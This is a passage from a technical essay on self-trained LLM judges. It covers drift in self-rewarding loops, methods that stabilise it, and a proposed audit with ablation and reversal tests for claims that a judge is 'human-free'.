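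The scores can't settle the matter, because two other language models, rather than people, judged the Solver's open-ended answers. Researchers could collect new human verdicts on the final Solver's answers to test whether the updated judge agrees with people more often than the frozen one does. Even if it does, the improvement could come from applying a known standard to unfamiliar answers. To demonstrate new knowledge, the loop would have to find, without help, a preference that is missing from every input, like the preference for poems about the sun that Wen and colleagues invented.

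### Drift in ordinary self-rewarding

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, ran self-rewarding for more rounds than Yuan and colleagues had, and on much smaller models. (The Wang team that built Self-Taught Evaluators is different from both this team and the one behind Temporal Self-Rewarding, below.) They tuned Llama 3 on about 3,400 human-annotated examples, then had it answer each new question five times and rank its own answers. An answer scored higher the more its probability had risen since the start of training. This score replaced written verdicts, which worked poorly in models of about 7 billion parameters. The top- and bottom-ranked answers became a pair for DPO. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of science, common-sense and mathematics questions.

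| Rounds of self-rewarding | Ordinary method | CREAM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.24 | 80.24 |
| 1 | 80.99 | 81.72 |
| 2 | 80.71 | 83.37 |
| 3 | 79.32 | 83.65 |
| 4 | 75.55 | 83.08 |
| 5 | 68.59 | 82.73 |

The ordinary method gained less than a point in the first round and lost more than 12 points over the next four. The researchers attribute the decline to forced choices between answers of similar quality. DPO treats these choices as certain, and the next round's model then ranks its answers partly by chance outcomes from the previous round.

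CREAM lowers this certainty by comparing the current model's ranking with the previous round's ranking of the same answers. Five answers form ten pairs. If the two models agree on the order of nine of them, the consistency rate $C$ for that question is 0.9. The researchers average this rate over all the questions and train on

$$-C \log \sigma(x) - (1-C)\log\big(1-\sigma(x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the difference between the scores of the top and bottom answers. Ordinary DPO always rewards a wider gap, whereas this loss is lowest when $\sigma(x) = C$, so training stops widening the gap once the model's confidence matches the consistency rate. Because $C$ is an average, it makes the model more cautious about every pair in the round and doesn't single out the doubtful ones.

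Several controls indicate that the method does more than slow training. After two rounds, CREAM averaged 83.37, compared with 81.32 for the ordinary loss at a quarter of its usual weight, 81.81 with an added penalty on large differences between the two answers' scores, and 81.29 with the consistency rate set by hand. With an outside reward model and the correct answers to the training questions, the score was 82.12, down from 83.09 the round before.

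Llama 2 is a weaker model, with much less knowledge to build on. After two rounds, its score fell from 49.35 to 40.08 with the ordinary method and rose only to 50.51 with CREAM, but it reached 59.35 with outside rewards. Checking a model against its earlier version seems to preserve its existing knowledge but not add the knowledge it lacks.

Consistency between rounds is also a poor measure of accuracy. By the second round, successive CREAM models agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 46% for the ordinary method, but Wang and colleagues found that the models ranked answers correctly at most 70% of the time. If both figures applied to the same pairs, two successive models would have made the same mistake on at least 22% of them, and comparing the two rounds can't detect mistakes they share.

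### Other ways to keep the loop stable

Meta-Rewarding, a 2024 extension of self-rewarding, tries to improve the judge by having the model evaluate its own judgements. This gives the judge training that ordinary self-rewarding doesn't, but the evaluations come from the same model, so they add no new information about people. RecurSE's late decline shows that such a check can deteriorate along with the judge.

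Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, identified a different problem. As a model improves, its worst answers improve too, and the pairs it learns from become harder to tell apart. They had GPT-4o-mini score the winning and losing answers of Llama 3.1 8B, and found that the gap between them shrank ninefold over four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. DPO changes the model's weights in proportion to

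$$\nabla \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y^- \mid x)$$

where each term is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that answer more likely. When the two answers are nearly alike, the terms almost cancel and the model learns little.

Their remedy takes the two answers from different stages of training. The initial model supplies the losing answer, unless the current model has written one that scores lower. The researchers then train a temporary model on these pairs and use its best answer as the winner if it beats the current model's best. Each round needs two training runs, so they compared two rounds of their method with four of ordinary self-rewarding. With their method, Llama 3.1 8B reached a win rate of 29.44% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 19.69% with the ordinary one. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.4 with their method and 21.5 with the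 ordinary one.

Shrinking differences between paired answers can't fully explain drift. They would make a model stop learning, but the Llama 3 model in the CREAM experiment became much worse, so its training pairs must still have been changing it. Temporal Self-Rewarding restores the strength of the training signal but not its accuracy, because the current model still scores all the answers. If that model has come to favour a bad habit that the initial model lacked, the wider gap between answers will reinforce the habit more strongly.

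Huang and colleagues express the same distinction mathematically in their analysis of G-Zero, which treats an answer written with a hint as better than one written without. For an idealised version of the system, they prove that the best model from any round falls short of the ideal by at most about

$$\varepsilon + \sqrt{\eta}$$

where $\varepsilon$ shrinks as the system collects more varied data and $\eta$ measures the errors in the labels. More data reduces the first term but leaves the second. The guarantee also applies only to the best round, and a developer still needs some way to tell which round that was.

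Kuba and colleagues stopped the drift in their self-play system by adding a written definition of a good exchange. Some other systems periodically use correct answers to recalibrate the judge. Both remedies stabilize the loop by adding more human input.

### Measuring what a loop can still learn

Since ordinary information can't grow inside a closed loop, Liu and colleagues argue in their position paper that researchers should track *learnable information* instead. For data $X$ and a learner of limited size and computing power, they look for the model $P$ that minimises

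$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

where $|P|$ is the length of the model's description and the other term is the cost of what the model still can't predict. The learnable information is the value of $|P|$ for the best model. Trivial data score low because a short description covers them, and random data score low because no description helps.

In practice, the researchers estimate it from how much a model's predictions improve during training. If encoding a token takes 5 bits when the model first processes it and 2 bits after training, that token adds 3 bits to the total.

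One experiment measured learnable information in a self-play coding system with three kinds of task: predicting a program's output, recovering its input, and writing a program from example inputs and outputs. Program-writing tasks contained the most learnable information. Over repeated rounds, the measure fluctuated sharply rather than growing steadily. The model also became worse at solving tasks, and the tasks it wrote collapsed into a few patterns.

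These small experiments support Liu and colleagues' claim that a loop can keep producing data without producing anything new to learn. But their measure of learnable information does not account for what people want. If a judge always rewards long introductions, a model can learn that pattern as readily as a useful one. Learnable information could therefore rise while the judge's verdicts move further from people's preferences. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that not all learnable information helps with a task, and that researchers have not yet validated the measure widely.

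They recommend three changes to self-play. The roles that write and check tasks should improve along with the one that solves them, the model should gain capacity as it learns, and the system should seek outside information. Only the third change can raise the limit on what a judge knows about people.

### Signals from outside the loop

Let $O$ be a signal from outside, such as the result of running some code or a user's reply. The limit then becomes

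$$I(H; S) + I(H; O \mid S)$$

and how much the second term adds depends on the signal. Running a program shows whether it works. This can correct a great many verdicts, because judges often misjudge facts about an answer, but it reveals little about $H$. The developer had already decided that working programs are better, and somebody had to choose the tests. A user's complaint depends directly on what a person wanted, so it can tell the judge something about $H$ that was missing from $S$. A loop that uses such complaints may well come to know more about people, but only because people have told it more.

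Users also want different things. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected critical replies from real conversations and used a model to judge which ones should apply to everyone who asked the same question. Only 47.9% were judged to apply. The rest included requests such as making a pasta recipe vegan, which help in serving one person but are misleading as a general standard.

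### Whether a judge recognises what feedback adds

Don-Yehiya and colleagues investigated why earlier research had found user feedback unhelpful. They took 500 difficult requests with answers from OpenAI's o3 and had Gemini 3 Flash write four faulty versions of each answer, using a different method to insert each error, for a total of 2,000. One method deleted an essential detail, for example changing an instruction to delete inactive users from a database into one to delete all users. Gemini also wrote feedback that a user might give. Two models then revised each faulty answer with and without the feedback.

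With the feedback, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors, up from 86.3% without it, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 80.8%, up from 49.2%. Even telling Qwen only that its answer was wrong raised its rate to 59.5% in a smaller test.

However, the judge often failed to notice the improvement. The researchers selected cases in which a model fixed the error with feedback but not without it, so the judge should have preferred the revision made with feedback. The stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly in only 54.6% of these cases for Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, compared with 80.9% for Qwen's.

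To test whether a model struggles to judge errors it can't fix, the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash compare pairs of Qwen's revisions in which only the revision made with feedback had removed the error. Gemini preferred the corrected answer in 87.7% of cases where it could fix the error without feedback, and in 72.2% of cases where it had needed feedback.

This is a serious problem for self-training, because the judge is least reliable where the model has most to learn. But the result is weaker than the paper's title implies. Gemini still chose correctly in nearly three quarters of the cases it couldn't fix alone. Some errors are also more difficult than others, which would make them harder both to fix and to spot. Gemini rated each error's difficulty when inserting it, so the researchers could check this by comparing errors with the same rating.

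Don-Yehiya and colleagues speculate that feedback contains a signal "not encoded in the model's weights", which self-improvement therefore couldn't supply. Their main experiment can't establish this, because the feedback was written by Gemini 3 Flash, not a user, after it had seen the correct answer and chosen the error. The feedback added knowledge of one particular mistake, which gives a judge no new information about human preferences.

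Another comparison suggests that the judge could often detect the errors but gave them too little weight. It chose the original answer over its faulty copy 96.6% to 99.4% of the time, depending on the type of error. It failed on fewer than 50 of these pairs in total, but on about 93 of the 205 pairs of Gemini revisions, so it must have been able to recognise the error in roughly half of those 93 or more. The revisions also differed in style and structure, and the researchers found that those made without feedback contained a larger share of stylistic changes. A judge that overvalues style could easily miss a small but important correction.

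The study's real conversations bear more directly on what people can add. In these, the judge preferred the revision that had dealt with the user's complaint in only 34% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen. But another model had decided which revisions dealt with the complaint, and it agreed with human annotators only a little more than would be expected by chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). On the artificial errors, kappa was 0.81.

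If the pattern holds in training, which the researchers expect but did not test, a developer who adds user feedback to a self-training loop would need to use that feedback to decide which answer counts as better. If the judge chose between the revised answers instead, it would discard some of the corrections that came from user feedback, and the next round would train on its choices.

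## How to test the claim that a judge is human-free

"Human-free" can mean three things. On the annotation reading, nobody labelled new examples for the training run. On the provenance reading, no human judgement went into anything the system was built from. On the dependence reading, the judge's verdicts don't depend on what people supplied. Each reading needs different evidence, and a judge can meet one without meeting another.

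### Three readings of the claim

On the annotation reading, a judge is human-free if nobody recorded new verdicts to train it. Developers usually mean this, and there is a good case for it. It fits their main reason for self-training, which is to avoid the cost of annotators, and it is easy to check because they know whether they paid anyone to label data.

A test that checks only for new labels misses inherited ones. Suppose a company trains a reward model on a million preference labels in March and starts self-training from that model in April. The April run uses no new labels, yet the finished judge may get most of its standards from the million old ones. Human labels can also enter through a helper model. Self-Rewarding Language Models used Llama 2-Chat to write its new instructions. Wen and colleagues put the human data behind the Llama 2 chat models at nearly 30,000 demonstrations and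 3 million preference judgements.

On the provenance reading, a judge is human-free only if no human judgement contributed to it at any stage. Readers who see the phrase without context will probably take it this way. It is also the right reading for anyone who wants a judge to check human opinion independently, since a judge derived from human ratings may repeat the raters' mistakes. But current language models learn from human text, which includes exam marks, film reviews and arguments about what makes a good answer, so none of them can pass. An untuned base model fails just as Llama 2-Chat does, so the test can't distinguish a model trained without Llama 2-Chat's three million labels from one trained with them.

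A judge's ancestry can also be impossible to trace. Wen and colleagues considered whether their pretrained models might already have learned the benchmark answers, but they couldn't check this directly because they don't have access to Llama's training text. Tracing ancestry is therefore better for recording what went into a judge than for giving a yes-or-no answer about whether it is human-free.

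On the dependence reading, a judge is human-free to the extent that changing what people supplied would leave its verdicts the same. This separates human inputs that affect the verdicts from those that don't. For example, Liu and colleagues, who built RecurSE, weighted the checker's error twice as heavily as the judge's when choosing which checkpoint to keep. They later found that any weight from 1.59 to 11.03 would have given the same stopping point, so the judge doesn't depend on the exact weight they chose.

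Testing the claim can take a lot of computation, because the developer usually has to change an input and train again. With six human inputs, training the full judge and six versions that each lack one input takes seven runs, or 21 if the developer trains each version three times to allow for chance. Testing every combination of inputs takes $2^6 = 64$ versions, or 192 runs with the same repeats. Few developers could retrain the starting model without its human data. The result also applies only to the change that the developer made. If a judge gives the same verdicts after the developer swaps one collection of user requests for another, it might still need requests from users.

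### An audit in five steps

The first four steps require only published papers and training logs, and they also help a developer decide which retraining experiments are worth paying for.

1. Trace the starting model and every outside model. Record the human data behind each one, and write "unreported" if its developer hasn't published this. Include models that affected only the choice of checkpoint. Yuan and colleagues, for instance, saved their model every 200 steps and had Claude 2 compare its answers on 253 validation examples with those of the previous checkpoint, to decide when to stop.

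2. Count the example judgements and note how the developer checked them. If a model wrote the judgements and human rankings determined which ones to keep, they count as human input.

3. Identify who wrote the instructions, the labelling rule and the judge prompt. If a model wrote the instructions, read the prompt it worked from. Chu and colleagues, for example, adapted J-Zero's task-writing prompt from G-Zero's and kept the practice of including two sample requests.

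4. Find every choice that relied on human-labelled data, including choices made in preliminary runs. Wen and colleagues adjusted one setting of Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) according to how fast the search ran, without using validation data. But they settled on about eight random starting labels because preliminary runs did badly with many more, and starting with none gave nearly random results. Recognising a bad result would normally take labelled data, and they don't specify which data they used.

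5. Remove, replace or reverse each input, retrain the judge and compare its verdicts with the original's.

Labels can also enter training by accident. Wen and colleagues suspected a leak because their results were so close to those from training on correct labels. They copied the dataset into a new file without the labels and ran the method again. One of them also reproduced the findings on a different model with separate code. Any developer who claims to have trained without labels could easily run the first check.

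### Measuring the effect of one input

Let $S$ be the full set of human inputs, and let $A(S)$ be the resulting judge's agreement with human verdicts on a fresh test set. The effect of removing input $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = A(S) - A(S \setminus \{i\})$$

where the last term is the agreement of a judge trained without $i$. A positive value means that the input raised agreement.

A test set is fresh if it was not used to build the training data or to make any earlier choice. New questions alone may not be enough if the same annotators supplied both the example judgements and the test verdicts, because removing the examples will then partly measure how well the judge had learned those annotators' tastes. Near-duplicates are another risk. Liu and colleagues grouped similar prompts and criteria, and kept each group entirely in either the training data or the evaluation data.

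Both judges see the same pairs of answers, so the comparison depends on the pairs that only one of them gets right. If these make up a share $d$ of $n$ pairs, the standard error of the effect is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d - \Delta_i^2}{n}}$$

With 1,000 pairs, $d = 0.15$ and an effect of 2 percentage points, the standard error is 1.2 points, which is too large to show that the input helped. With 4,000 pairs it is 0.6 points. This calculation allows for chance in the choice of test pairs but not in training, so the developer should also repeat the runs. Verdicts on the same prompt tend to be right or wrong together, so Liu and colleagues resampled whole prompts when they estimated their uncertainty.

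A judge needs instructions to practise on and a model to start from, so a test has to replace these inputs rather than remove them, and the result measures the effect of the swap. Chu and colleagues tried J-Zero with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct instead of Qwen3-4B-Base as the Challenger and Solver, and kept the same ready-made judge. The average gain from training fell from about 10 points to about 1. The two models differ in family, size and previous tuning, so it's unclear from this experiment which difference caused the drop.

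To make a removal easier to interpret, the developer should keep the amount of training data the same, as Lin and colleagues did in one comparison of majority votes with dataset answers. The developer should also separate bad judgement from bad formatting. A base model without example judgements may fail mainly because a program can't read its verdicts. Comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to "A" and "B" would measure its preference even when its written verdict is unreadable.

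### Why the effects may not add up

If the starting model and the example judgements both teach a judge to mark down rude answers, removing either one has little effect, because the judge still learns this from the other. Removing both could change many verdicts. Two inputs can also depend on each other. For instance, a detailed list of criteria does little for a model that can't follow instructions.

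J-Zero's two labelling rules seem to show both patterns. The table shows how many points the Solver's average score fell when Chu and colleagues left out the pairs produced by one rule or both. When both kinds are left out, the Judge has no training data and stays frozen.

| Pairs left out | Loss on checkable tasks | Loss on open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition pairs | 1.18 | 2.10 |
| Solver–Challenger pairs | 0.70 | 1.26 |
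| Sum of the two losses | 1.88 | 3.36 |
| Both kinds together | 1.66 | 4.44 |

On checkable tasks, removing both kinds reduced performance by slightly less than the sum of the separate losses, as if the two kinds partly depended on each other, but the 0.22-point difference could easily be chance. On open-ended tasks, removing both reduced performance by about a third more than the sum, as if each kind could partly make up for the absence of the other. A developer therefore can't assume that removing one input at a time will show how much each contributes. Inputs that probably teach the same thing also need to be removed together.

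### Counting changed verdicts

A judge's overall agreement can stay almost the same while many of its verdicts change. Let $b$ be the share of test pairs that the original judge gets right and the new one gets wrong, and let $c$ be the share for which the opposite is true. When the judge must pick one of two answers,

$$\Delta_i = b - c, \qquad \text{share of verdicts changed} = b + c$$

If $b$ is 10% and $c$ is 9%, agreement falls by only one percentage point even though 19% of the verdicts change. A developer who looked only at agreement would conclude that the input hardly mattered.

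Averages over different kinds of task can mislead in the same way. When Chu and colleagues started J-Zero from a 3-billion-parameter judge instead of the 8-billion-parameter one, the score on checkable tasks fell by 1.76 points and the score on open-ended tasks rose by 1.52. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the overall score fell by only 0.11 points even though the starting judge mattered.

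Some verdicts will change even if the inputs stay the same. The Self-Taught Evaluators judge, for example, changed about a fifth of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. A developer should train two judges on identical inputs, measure how often they disagree, and attribute only disagreement above that rate to removing the human input. It also helps to read a sample of the pairs whose verdicts changed, because a 3% change spread over all subjects probably matters less than one that affects mostly medical questions.

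### A reversal test

Removing an input may not reveal its influence if the judge learned the same preference elsewhere. In a reversal test, the developer instead replaces the input with its opposite. For example, a prompt that rewards detail is replaced with one that rewards brevity. The developer then retrains the judge and checks whether its verdicts change to match.

Yuan and colleagues' five-point prompt would suit this test. It gives one point for covering a substantial part of the question, and comprehensiveness is one of the conditions for another. A reversed version could award those points for settling the question in as few words as possible. It should keep the points for relevance and usefulness, because otherwise the judge might learn to prefer bad answers instead of short ones. Each test pair should contain two correct answers that differ mainly in how much detail they give.

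In an invented example, a judge trained with the original prompt picks the more detailed answer in 70% of pairs. The figure is 68% when the prompt doesn't mention detail and 35% when the prompt is reversed. The drop to 35% shows that the prompt can override the preference for detail. The removal result alone would suggest that the prompt has almost no influence, perhaps because the starting model already prefers detail. If the reversed figure had been 66%, the preference would have to come mainly from something other than the prompt, most likely the starting model.

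A developer can reverse labels too. When Wang and colleagues combined the HelpSteer2 ratings, each point of verbosity reduced an answer's total by 0.4. The reversed rule would add 0.4 instead. Let $v$ be the difference between two answers in verbosity, and $q$ the difference between their weighted totals on the other ratings. The original label depends on the sign of $q - 0.4v$ and the reversed label on the sign of $q + 0.4v$, so they disagree only when

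$$|q| < 0.4\,|v|$$

The developer can count these pairs before training. If they make up 5% of the data, a small change in the judge's verdicts would be weak evidence that the judge doesn't depend on its labels.

The effect of a reversed prompt also depends on the pipeline. In Self-Rewarding Language Models, the judge's scores determine which answers win, so a preference for brevity would pass into the next round's preference pairs. In Self-Taught Evaluators, the expected verdicts come from constructed pairs and don't depend on the judge prompt. The filter would discard judgements in which brevity led to an unexpected verdict and keep those that cited brevity but reached the expected one. The finished judge might then give different reasons for mostly the same verdicts. Wang and colleagues didn't run such a test, so this is a prediction.

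Wen and colleagues ran a small reversal test on ICM by starting its search on TruthfulQA with labels that were all wrong instead of random. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model became moderately less accurate, but the search still worked because later steps could correct early mistakes.

### Six systems under the audit

The table applies the first four steps of the audit to the main version of each system. "Unreported" means the developers didn't say whether a model, dataset or choice drew on human data. The table leaves out final scoring because scoring doesn't change the judge.

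| System | Human-tuned starting model | Outside models in training | Example judgements | Human-written instructions | Labelling rule | Judge prompt | Human-labelled data for selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Rewarding | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| Self-Taught Evaluators | Present | Present | Absent | Present | Present | Present | Unreported |
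| Vision-language judge | Unreported | Absent | Absent | Unreported | Present | Present | Present |
| J-Zero | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent | Present | Absent | Present |
| RecurSE | Unreported | Present | Absent | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| ICM | Absent | Present | Absent | Present | Present | Present | Unreported |

In all six systems, researchers wrote the rule for what counts as better. For RecurSE the rule is the checker's 0-to-4 scale, and for ICM it is the requirement that labels predict one another without contradiction.

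The number of inputs marked "present" is a poor measure of how much people contributed. Self-Rewarding has all seven, but it used a few thousand human examples and started from a base model. J-Zero has only three, but one is a finished reward model that may have taken far more human work to build. J-Zero's judge has no prompt because it returns a number without reading written criteria. Its standards come from earlier preference training, which makes them harder to inspect.

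Yuan and colleagues count as using human-labelled data for selection because they scored two judge prompts against human rankings and used the one that did better. ICM counts as using outside models because other models wrote the answers it labels. Lin and colleagues took at most 10,000 questions from each of LLaVA-OneVision's component datasets, but they don't specify how many of those questions were written by people. Their starting model and RecurSE's had very probably learned from human examples, but neither team describes that data.

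### RecurSE worked in full

The main RecurSE judge began as Qwen3.5-9B, and the human data behind that model is unreported. Outside models supplied a good deal of the training material. Commercial models had written the criteria, but the dataset contained no answers to judge, so Liu and colleagues had other models write four for each request. One came from a group of small models, two from a middle group and one from a group of strong models that included GPT-4.1. (They give the total as 16 models, but their list has 18 names.)

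RecurSE's training used no example judgements. For comparison, the researchers trained the same model to imitate judgements from four stronger models instead of using the self-checking reward. This version scored 64.2% on the human-verified criteria with 6,400 examples and 70.2% with about 17,000, while RecurSE scored 73.7%. Self-checking therefore did better than imitation, at least with this many examples.

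People wrote the general rules for writing criteria, the judge prompt, the checker's instructions and many of the requests. The checker's instructions seem to matter a lot. In one experiment, the researchers dropped the check on the judge's reasoning and rewarded verdicts that agreed with the majority of the judge's own attempts. Accuracy peaked at 65.3% but ended at 56.5%, below the untrained model's 60.8%.

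Human-labelled data entered through the 100 prompts used to select the judge. A tester can remove that influence without retraining by using the judge saved at the last planned step instead. On four other tests, the last-step judge averaged 5.5 points below the best score reached at any checkpoint, compared with 1.2 for the selected judge. For the Gemma model, the last-step judge fell short by 0.95 points and the selected judge by 0.49. Liu and colleagues report no experiment that removed or reversed the human-written requests, the rules behind the criteria or the human data behind the starting model, so the effects of those inputs are unknown.

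This evidence supports a claim such as "We used no human labels in the training reward. Models wrote the criteria under rules that people wrote, and 100 human-verified prompts determined when training stopped. The human data behind the starting model is unreported." Liu and colleagues say something close to this in their limitations section, where they explain that they keep human labels out of the reward "rather than eliminating human verification from the end-to-end evaluation pipeline".

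### Wording the claim and publishing it

An accurate claim specifies which kind of human input is missing and from which stage. Self-Taught Evaluators can accurately claim "no new human preference labels in the training loop", but should also mention the tuned starting model and the human-written instructions. J-Zero could replace "zero data" with "no outside preference data after starting from a trained reward model". Lin and colleagues can claim "no human preference annotations in training" if they add that partly human-labelled benchmarks influenced when training stopped. Self-Rewarding could describe its human input as "a small human seed set and no new human labels in later rounds".

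None of the six supports the claim "human-free" without qualification. ICM supports the strongest claim, "no human labels in training and no instruction-tuned starting model", but its developers would still need to mention the task description and the consistency rule.

Model cards and datasheets could carry these statements. Model cards, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), have sections for a model's training and evaluation data. Datasheets, from *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021) by Gebru and colleagues, cover who collected a dataset and how they labelled it. Neither format was designed to track human judgement from one model to the next. A judge's model card would need an entry for each input in the audit, with links to the cards of the starting model and any outside models.

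Developers are in the best position to write these entries, because other researchers can easily get them wrong. In a table comparing RecurSE with earlier systems, Liu and colleagues list Self-Taught Evaluators as stopping after a fixed number of passes through the data, but Wang and colleagues used a held-out set to choose between versions.

### Whether removing people is the right goal

A critic could reject the goal of making a judge human-free. A judge used in training influences which answers a model learns to give, and those answers affect many people who had no part in building the model. On this view, the judge's standards are legitimate only because people supplied them and can change them. Standards that nobody had endorsed would lack that legitimacy, even if the judge applied them consistently.

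Developers of self-trained judges accept part of this argument. Wen and colleagues leave the writing of standards to people. Liu and colleagues do too, and they also recommend regular human spot checks in fields such as medicine and law.

One reply is that human labels don't automatically make a judge legitimate. A small group of annotators following a company's guidelines can't speak for everyone the judge affects, and their individual verdicts may be a poor guide to what a larger group thinks. On Alpaca, a judge trained on ICM's own labels predicted the majority view of four people better than a judge trained on single annotators' labels. Carefully chosen standards and fewer labels might therefore represent people better than many hurried verdicts. The reply is strongest where answers can be checked, since the validity of a proof doesn't depend on whether people endorse it.

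Written principles work less well on contested questions, because they leave a lot to interpretation and people often discover what they want only when they see a particular answer. People find out that a principle works badly by judging individual cases and complaining about them. It is therefore more important to keep the human input that lets people set, check and revise the standard than to keep thousands of labels on clear-cut cases.

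The objection also changes what counts as a good result on the dependence test. If reversing a human input leaves the verdicts unchanged, people can't use that input to correct the judge. This should worry anyone responsible for the judge's decisions, though it may please a developer who wants to save money.
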